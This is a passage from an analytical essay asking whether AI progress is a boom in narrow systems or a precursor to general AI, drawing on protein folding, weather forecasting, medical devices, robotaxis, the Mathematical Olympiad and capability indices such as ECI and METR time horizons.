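### Whether people are general

Humans are the standard of generality in all these measures except that of Dhar and colleagues. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think this is an error. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and making sense of a scene, and that people mistake these skills for generality because they can't see what lies outside them. Their main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is about as good at chess as a human can get but loses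 easily to an ordinary computer program. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is only much less bad than other people.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough, and that a person with finite life and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

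People and chess programs are both specialised relative to the set of all possible problems, but this has little bearing on whether AI is narrow. Almost all of those problems are meaningless to anyone, like memorising random strings of digits. People care about the difference between a program that plays only chess and a person who can play chess badly, cook dinner, fill in a tax form and learn to drive, and that difference remains even if both are called specialised.

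Goldfeder and colleagues support their case for specialised AI with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every possible problem. This is weak support, because real tasks aren't a random sample of possible problems, and skills such as reading help with many of them. Their practical argument is stronger. Training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity, and AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein structures by concentrating on them. But they also mention models that send each query to a specialised part of the network. Judged by the tasks it can do, such a model is as general as any other, so internal specialisation doesn't have to reduce breadth.

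In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject the word "general" and don't want human performance as the yardstick. The goal is still broad, and it is more demanding than most definitions of AGI because a system has to be able to surpass people at everything people do.

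If their usage caught on, calling the present a narrow stage would mean very little, because today's models, every human being and any possible successor would all be narrow.

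## The growth of specialised systems

Whether or not chatbots count as narrow AI, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins does. If narrow AI is growing explosively anywhere, it should be in specialised systems like this. Several fields that use them have years of records, but most of these count how many systems exist or how much people use them. Few measure how well the systems work, and those that do show much less dramatic growth.

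### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it by computer, and the second version (2020) is a good example of how a specialised system works.

The program starts with the protein's sequence of amino acids. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions have tended to change together during evolution, they are probably touching in the folded protein, because a change at one requires a compensating change at the other. A neural network keeps one table of the lined-up sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions, and it uses each table to refine the other. It also keeps the pairs geometrically consistent, so that if position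 A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A further stage converts the result into three-dimensional coordinates, and the program repeats the process several times. It learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had already worked out.

AlphaFold 2 can't play chess or summarise a letter because it accepts only amino-acid sequences and produces only coordinates. Methods of this kind also have limits on problems closely related to protein folding. RNA is another chain molecule that folds, but Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found that these methods were no better at RNA than older techniques. They think the most likely reason is that the archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from, with only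 116 RNA-only entries released in 2024. The methods also struggle with antibodies attached to their targets, probably because an antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history for the methods to use.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues run CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. Its main accuracy score for single proteins is

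GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids placed within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with percentages of 80, 90, 98 and 100 would score 92.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 raised the median of the best scores for protein structure prediction above 90. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out by then. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the progress between those two rounds "very subtle". Scores have levelled off because predictions for most single proteins already match laboratory measurements about as well as the errors in those measurements allow.

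Harder tasks had more room for improvement, but progress slowed there too. For complexes of several proteins, accuracy jumped between 2020 and 2022 and then rose only a little, and an easier set of targets may explain part of that small rise. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* describes the problem as still unsolved. More than 30% of the targets were very challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Predictions of how tightly drug-like molecules bind to proteins were poor, and they didn't improve when the organisers supplied the true structures, so skill at predicting structures evidently doesn't carry over much to predicting binding strength. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that advances "seem to have stalled", although they expect more data and better algorithms to restart progress.

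Use of AlphaFold has grown since its public database opened in 2021, and Google DeepMind (2025) puts its users at more than three million researchers in over 190 countries. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, the number of predicted structures rose 12%, from 214.7 million in version 4 to 241.1 million in version 6, the October 2025 update, because the database was matched to a newer catalogue of known proteins. In March 2026 the database added its first complexes. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports 1.7 million high-confidence predictions for pairs of identical proteins, about one in twelve of the total, and another 18 million with lower confidence.

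On accuracy, then, the field had one or two great leaps followed by a plateau. "Breakthrough" describes that better than "explosion".

### The number of biology models

AlphaFold is one of many biological AI models. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, nearly half of them for designing proteins or small molecules. Epoch AI's previous collection had 361, but the difference doesn't measure growth, because the new search was far wider and used language models to sift about 34,000 candidate papers. The list does show that there are a great many specialised systems. They are not all independent, since 253 are adapted from an existing model, including 58 from the ESM-2 family.

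Computing power provides a better record of growth over time. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that the computation used to train models on biological sequences was growing by a factor of 8 to 10 a year. Epoch AI later found that growth had slowed. For the largest protein language models, which learn from sequences much as chatbots learn from text, it slowed around May 2021 to a factor of about 3.7 a year. For specialised protein models such as AlphaFold, it slowed around May 2022 to a factor of 2.2 a year.

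These estimates are rough. Each rests on fewer than 20 models, and the range for specialised models is 1.1 to 7.4 times a year. But growth of 2.2 times a year would still double the computation every ten or eleven months, which would count as explosive in most industries. Computation is only an input, however, and Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit biology models more than computation does. If so, more computation may not make them much more capable.

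NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), based partly on interviews with experts, describes recent progress in biological tools as refinement rather than a fundamental shift. But within two to five years, NTI expects self-reinforcing loops in which an AI system designs a molecule, has a robotic laboratory test it and retrains on the result, with each round improving the next. In an early version, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments with the company Ginkgo Bioworks. However, automated laboratories still mostly handle one fixed type of work each, and GPT-5 is a general-purpose model, not a specialised one.

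### Weather forecasting

Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell, whereas machine-learned models skip the equations. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of past weather. It takes two snapshots of the global weather six hours apart and predicts the next one. Each prediction then serves as a new snapshot, and 40 steps produce a ten-day forecast. The forecast takes under a minute on a single specialised chip, and in Google DeepMind's tests it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

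Forecasting centres adopted such models quickly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025, and in July 2025 it added a version that produces many forecasts at once to show the range of possible outcomes. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a set of models, including one adapted from GraphCast.

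The new models need far less computing. NOAA said that one forecast from its main new model used 0.3% of the computing resources of the conventional equivalent. The gains in accuracy are useful but much smaller. The European centre reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, and NOAA's first version was worse than the old system at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. For comparison, conventional forecasts had improved by roughly a day per decade, so a six-day forecast became about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

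In weather forecasting, therefore, adoption rose quickly, the computing needed for a forecast fell sharply, and ability improved moderately. There is little sign that these gains are producing further gains. The learned models depend on the physics-based systems they are supposed to replace, which reconstructed the past weather used for training and usually estimate the current conditions from which forecasts start.

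### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. A typical one is software that flags a possible bleed on a brain scan. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted ten authorisations in the first ten years, starting in 1995, and 253 in 2024 alone. IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services, gives 6 for 2015 and 295 for 2025, nearly a fiftyfold rise, or a doubling about every 21 months. But the yearly number rose by only about 17% between 2024 and 2025. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

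If "explosion" means many more systems, the growth of the FDA's list is the best example in this section. Some of that growth may come from how the FDA compiles the list, though. IntuitionLabs explains that the FDA looks for AI-related terms in public summaries of its decisions and warns that the list is not comprehensive. As "AI" became a better selling point, manufacturers had more reason to mention it in those summaries.

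The number of authorisations is also poor evidence of ability. About 96% of the devices that FDA Law Blog counted were authorised through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Many similar scan readers could therefore be authorised without any improvement in ability. An audit of 691 devices, cited by IntuitionLabs, found incomplete reporting of study design, sample size and patient outcomes, so the published evidence doesn't establish how capable the devices are either.

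The growth is also uneven. Radiology accounted for 76% of the devices at the end of 2025. A study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that growth was concentrated in specialties with many images, while many others that do much of the country's clinical work had few devices. Hospitals have large archives of scans, which suit systems that learn from labelled images, but more programs for reading chest X-rays do not help specialties such as psychiatry.

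The Medical Futurist says that no authorised device was using generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. This is at least as likely to reflect regulation as any superiority of specialised systems in medicine. The FDA authorises a device for a stated purpose, and a model that will answer any question is hard to test against a single purpose. In its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA also asked manufacturers in 2025 to make language-model functions easier to identify, so some could have gone unnoticed.

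### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Over those 22 months, weekly rides doubled every six to seven months on average, similar to the pace METR found for the time horizons of general-purpose models.

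Waymo's growth has slowed, which the average does not show. Quartz reported that Waymo reached 100,000 rides a week about three months after reporting 50,000. It passed 250,000 in April 2025, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that the next doubling took about eleven months. In November 2026 the investment research firm Sacra still gave the figure as "more than 500,000", but that may only be the last milestone Waymo announced, and actual ridership could be much higher. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported a plan to double again by the end of the year.

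Waymo could also add rides without driving any better. Much of the increase came from more cars and from new cities, four of them in February 2026, and a taxi company with human drivers could expand in the same way. Sacra's figures are about 4,000 vehicles and 500,000 trips a week, or roughly 18 trips per car per day.

Waymo's rides show that its cars drive reasonably well, since the company couldn't otherwise put thousands of driverless cars on public roads. Waymo (2026) offers more direct evidence. It reports 270 million autonomous miles and estimates that its cars prevented 841 crashes that would have injured someone, or about three per million miles. If that is right, the cars are much safer than human drivers on comparable roads. But the estimate is the company's own, and a cumulative total doesn't show whether the driving is improving faster each year.

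The doublings have become slower, which suggests that this growth isn't strongly self-reinforcing. Growth should have sped up if more rides were producing enough driving data to improve the software and attract more riders, whose fares then paid for more cars. The fares don't yet pay for the cars, either. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division includes other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's, but investors' money is clearly funding the expansion. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

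### AI in scientific papers

Individual fields could be unrepresentative, so a wider survey is useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million research papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics to study scientists who use AI rather than those who invent it. The latest version of the paper covers 1980 to 2025.

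Nobody could read that many papers, so they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts. Twelve experts then labelled a sample of 1,320 papers by hand. Measured against those labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall (R), the share of AI papers that get flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

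If precision and recall were equal, the classifier would miss one AI paper in eight, and one in eight of the papers it flagged would not be about AI. The error could be larger across the whole collection, because AI papers were presumably much more common in the experts' sample, which would raise the measured precision. The classifier flagged 310,957 papers, 0.75% of the total, so a random sample of 1,320 would contain only about ten of them. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary paper in a thousand, it would add about 41,000 false positives. Such errors affect the total number of AI papers more than the trend.

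Hao and colleagues divide the years since 1980 into three eras: traditional machine learning from 1980 to 2014, deep learning from 2015 to 2022, and generative AI from 2023. By 2025 the share of papers using AI had grown about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology, with the other fields in between. Even in biology, that averages out to a doubling only every eight years or so over the 45 years. But scientists' use of AI grew faster in each era than in the one before, whether measured by papers or by researchers.

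Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. They also become research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persists among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI causes it. Ambition and good funding, for example, might lead a scientist both to take up AI and to publish a lot.

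The results for science as a whole are less favourable. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another language model to place each paper at a point in an abstract space where similar papers lie close together. They then compared how much of the space equal-sized batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to engage with each other. The availability of data explained where AI use was concentrated, but the importance of a topic and its funding did not.

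The same pattern appears in medical devices and protein structure. Specialised AI grows quickly where someone has already collected a large, well-organised set of examples, and makes little progress in neighbouring fields where nobody has. This kind of growth could spread through hundreds of fields, one dataset at a time, without producing a system that can handle a new field. That fits the view that the present is only a boom in narrow AI better than the view that it is a precursor to general AI.

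Hao and colleagues mention a specialised program that helped to speed up deep learning by discovering faster ways to multiply matrices, its basic operation. This is self-feeding growth in I. J. Good's sense, but on a small scale. Somewhat faster multiplication saves time on every later model, but it doesn't help anyone find an even faster method.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

If general-purpose models are overtaking specialised ones, the growing supply of specialised systems is the wrong indicator. The clearest example of this overtaking is at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each.

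In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced two specialised systems for mathematics. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A language model first translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then practised on them by trial and error, and each proof that Lean accepted was used to train it for harder problems. AlphaGeometry 2, which solved geometry problems, paired a language model that suggested extra lines and points with a program that worked out what followed from them.

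In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems by hand into Lean, a formal proof language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours. Both systems were specialised for mathematics and could not have answered a question about history.

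A year later, general-purpose models did better. An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini, in a mode called Deep Think, solved five of the six problems within the time limit, reading them in ordinary English and writing ordinary proofs. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model that it hadn't built specially for the contest.

| Year | System | Kind | Points | Gold threshold | Who marked the proofs |
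|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised | 28 | 29 | Two mathematicians, including the chair of that year's problem selection committee |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General-purpose | 35 | 35 | The contest's official coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General-purpose | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |

The organisers confirmed only Gemini's score. They said they couldn't check how much computing power the AI companies had used or whether people had helped. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could examine them, but its result doesn't have the same standing as Gemini's.

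Several facts make the seven extra points less significant. The problems differ from year to year, and both general-purpose models failed to solve the last problem in 2025. Google DeepMind had also prepared Gemini for the event with a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. The publicly available models at the time did far worse. When the MathArena project tested them on the same problems, the best scored 13 points, well below a bronze medal.

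Specialised systems also kept up. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built around Lean, solved five of the 2025 problems too, and its proofs were machine-checked, unlike proofs written in English. But a company no longer needed a system built for mathematics to reach near-gold performance, as had seemed necessary in 2024. By 2026 the contest was no longer much of a test for the best models, and attention had moved to harder problem sets such as FrontierMath.

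In 2024 the systems with this mathematical ability could do only mathematics, but a year later systems that could also draft a contract had it. This counts against calling the present a boom in narrow AI. It counts less against the view that narrow AI is a precursor to general AI if the specialised work helped general systems gain this ability. Google DeepMind did train Deep Think on theorem-proving data, but that doesn't show how much the earlier systems contributed.

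### Other fields, and where specialised systems still lead

General-purpose models have also caught up with specialised systems in translation. For years the best translation systems were trained only to translate. In the 2024 round of WMT, the field's annual competition, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, in the top group for most of the language pairs.

In a more recent case, developers in 2025 were building dedicated "scientific agents" to run biology software for researchers. By spring 2026, according to NTI, general coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex had made that software more accessible than the dedicated agents had a year earlier. A biologist can now describe an analysis in English and have a general-purpose model write the program, run it and fix the errors.

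Specialised tools remain ahead at the underlying predictions. NTI cites a benchmarking study from November 2025 which found that broad DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene is and which mutations change its activity. Further training on the specific task might close the gap. The broad models were trained only on DNA, so the study doesn't directly compare a chatbot with a specialised model, but it shows that breadth can reduce accuracy even within one science. The lead of specialised tools is clearer in protein structure prediction, since most of the methods in the 2024 CASP round, and especially the successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold.

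Mathematics and translation both consist of text, the material on which general-purpose models train, and in mathematics a computer can often check the answer. This may explain why general-purpose models have closed the gap with specialised systems more in these fields than in predicting atomic positions or air pressure. Those are measurements, and people don't write enough of them down in sentences for a language model to learn the pattern. If this is right, specialised systems should keep their lead longest where the data are numerical and hard to collect, though this is only a guess from a handful of cases.

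General-purpose models can also take over a field's work by using specialised systems as tools, without matching those systems' abilities themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, along with a plugin that connects its Codex coding tool to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. A user could ask for a protein design without needing to know which specialised program did the calculation. Despite its specialisation, GPT-Rosalind beat the ordinary GPT-5.4 on only six of eleven tasks in one set of biology tests.

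GPT-Rosalind is hard to classify as narrow or general, because OpenAI built it for one domain but from the same kind of model as its general-purpose systems. Epoch AI's list of 1,196 biology models also mixes the two categories, with leading general-purpose language models alongside programs that can only score mutations.

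## The growth of general-purpose models

General-purpose models have caught up with specialised systems in mathematics and translation, so how fast they improve matters more to the claim than how many scan-reading products are on sale. Their improvement is also harder to measure than a count of driverless taxi rides, because a test of ability stops being useful once models master it. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that two models of different ability can both score 0% on a test that is too hard for them, or 100% on one that is too easy. A single test can therefore track progress only while models score somewhere in between.

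### Many benchmarks, one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

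A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once. Models that have taken two tests link those tests. If the models that score 90% on an old test get only 20% on a new one, the new one must be harder. A later model can then be placed on the same scale without taking the old test.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.3. A model with an ECI of 130 should score about 5%, one with 140 50%, one with 150 about 95%, and one with 160 about 99.8%. The increase from 150 to 160 barely changes the score on this benchmark, but it would make a larger difference on a harder one.

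The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum score. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
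| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Autumn 2026 | 169.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 173.4 |

The figures up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September. The last two come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as new results arrive, so a model's score can move by a point or so between editions. The early scores are also less certain than they look; the 90% range for GPT-4 is about 121 to 130.

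### Dating the acceleration

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. Such a date comes from fitting two straight lines that meet at a bend and choosing the bend date that leaves the smallest errors. Epoch AI also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, but dates it to October 2024.

The April date is puzzling because Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of steps before they answer, and OpenAI didn't release the first of them until September 2024. The likely explanation is that the line fitted to the scores can bend but can't jump. If scores jumped in September, the line would fit them best if it started climbing more steeply some months earlier.

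A later analysis by Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. The reasoning line started in September 2024, nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line. If extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in about February 2024, well before any reasoning model existed. A bend in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September, and it's safer to say that progress sped up during 2024 than to name a month. The slower rate before the bend is also based partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI says to treat with caution.

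### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a unit that people can understand without a formula. METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took them between one second and 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

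where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, since it may finish much sooner.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
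| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Most of these values appear in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the Mythos figure from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

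Estimates of the doubling time for this series vary. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives the familiar figure of seven months for the whole period since 2019, which implies about 3.3-fold growth a year. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (about sevenfold growth a year), or every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold).

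The answer depends heavily on where the trend starts. A recent start describes the present better, but it leaves fewer models to fit a line to, so one exceptional model can change the slope a lot. Over two years, the slowest of the three rates would multiply the horizon by about 11 and the fastest by about 300.

The latest measurements don't settle the matter, because too few of the tasks are hard enough for the newest models. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's range for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours six months earlier, the bottom of that range implies a doubling time of about eight months and the top about six weeks. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement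 is "extremely noisy."

METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable because the original tasks stopped at about that length. Above it, the curve describes tasks that hardly anyone has tried. Globaia reports roughly 17 hours for April 2026 and includes METR's warning. A jump from 17 hours to 40 would be very weak evidence that progress had accelerated again.

### How long hard tests last

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the company's new model, which would leave later models almost no room to improve on Tier 4.

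Part of that rise came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for problems in the first version of FrontierMath, and the 88% score is for the second version. With an answer key wrong that often, even a perfect mathematician would score below 60% on the first version. But errors on this scale can't explain most of a rise from under 10% to 98%.

Under the ECI formula, a collapse like this can happen without an explosion in capability. Scores on a single test stay near zero for a long time, rise quickly and then flatten, even if the ability behind them grows at a constant pace. With a slope of 0.3, a rise from 10% to 90% takes about 15 points of capability, or roughly a year of progress at the steady rate since 2024.

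Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, has remained more useful. Claude Fable 5 led with 53.3% in June 2026, according to The Decoder. In September, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reported 65.0% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for Astra. The September models could use tools such as web search, so their scores may not be comparable with the June score. Still, the exam distinguished September's two leading models, which a test with a top score of 98% does poorly.

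Tests have to be replaced as models master them, and the choice of replacements affects the results. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, revised its index twice within about a week in September 2026. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had mastered, and added harder tests of practical work. Fable 5.1 fell from 66 points to 57 and then 53, while Astra fell from 61 to 55 and then 53, so a five-point lead became a tie even though neither model had changed. The company also raised the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45%, to make it harder for models to score well by memorising answers.

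### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

Over two or three years, steady exponential growth, a single change of rate and continuing acceleration can look much alike. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to tell them apart. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. (On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line.)

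Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, which makes it the mathematical version of a singularity. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Testing the predictions matters because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still be useless for forecasting.

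On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a single jump and a trend two to three times as steep. One straight line was enough for WeirdML, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The result isn't decisive, because for any one measure, several of the curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well.

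The record ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If each advance had strongly sped up the next, the rate should have been noticeably higher in the second period.

In autumn 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 173.4, about 11 points above Fable 5. The gain took about five months, nearly twice the earlier pace. But the score is still within the 90% prediction range of Epoch AI's straight-line projection, though near the top. The projection for 12 November was 168.0, with a range from 164.5 to 174.1.

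There were similar signs of acceleration in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several of them and warned that one striking result might come from an unusually large increase in computing power that companies couldn't sustain. By June the ECI was within a point of its trend line. The autumn jump could fade in the same way, or it could be the start of a lasting acceleration. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

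For now, the data best support one change of rate in 2024 followed by fast, steady growth. If five ECI points still equal one doubling of the time horizon, then at 14 points a year, the length of tasks that models can do grows about sevenfold a year. That is explosive in the everyday sense, but it isn't evidence of an explosion in I. J. Good's sense. Steady growth doesn't rule one out, because help from AI could be making up for research problems that keep getting harder.

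### Broad models and a narrower acceleration

These models are hard to call narrow, because the same ones set records in mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. A high ECI is also some evidence of breadth, since Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

The range now also includes physical tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new model beat most systems built to control robots. This is a company's account of its own product, but it extends the pattern from the Mathematical Olympiad to a field where specialised systems had seemed less likely to be overtaken.

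Progress is uneven, though. In the results that thezvi collected, Fable 5.2 completed 51.4% of a set of business workflows, up from 42.5% for the best earlier Claude model. On a set of legal assignments, Fable 5.2 scored 7.2%, up from 6.4% for the best earlier Claude model, and on one programming test it did worse than the older Claude Opus 5.5. A general index averages over such differences, so it can rise steadily while some abilities hardly improve.

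The abilities that the tests leave out matter more for the claim. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks are easy to turn into tests and to use for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. AI companies have therefore put a lot of effort into the skills that the best-known charts measure. WeirdML tests models in conditions that this training hasn't focused on, which may be why progress there didn't speed up.

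The models may therefore be broad while the acceleration is fairly narrow. This possibility also weakens the apparent agreement between the ECI and METR's horizon. If both rely on tasks that are easy to check, they could start rising faster in the same year for the same reason, without a similar change in work that is hard to score.

Most work is of the second kind. Lee notes that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal can change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. It is hard to build any of this into an automatic test. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes the charts badly misleading. He cites OpenAI's internal data on real research work, in which the length of task that AI could do with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October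 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This is a good reason to distrust the extrapolations, but it is less of a problem for METR's measurements, which cover a particular set of software tasks and aren't meant to represent a researcher's whole job.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons outside software, including for self-driving and the use of a computer through its screen. The horizons for computer use were far shorter than those for software but grew at a similar rate, while those for self-driving grew more slowly. METR warns that much of the data was less robust than in its original work, because few of these benchmarks record how long each task takes a person.

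If the pattern holds, AI ability is growing outside programming too, but the length of task AI can do varies by domain. A model could handle a day of coding and still get stuck after a few minutes of clicking through menus. Similar doubling times wouldn't close that gap. If the task lengths a model can handle in two domains differ by a factor of 50 and both double every six months, they will still differ by a factor of 50 in five years, although the shorter one will by then be long enough for many ordinary jobs.

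### Half the time and most of the time

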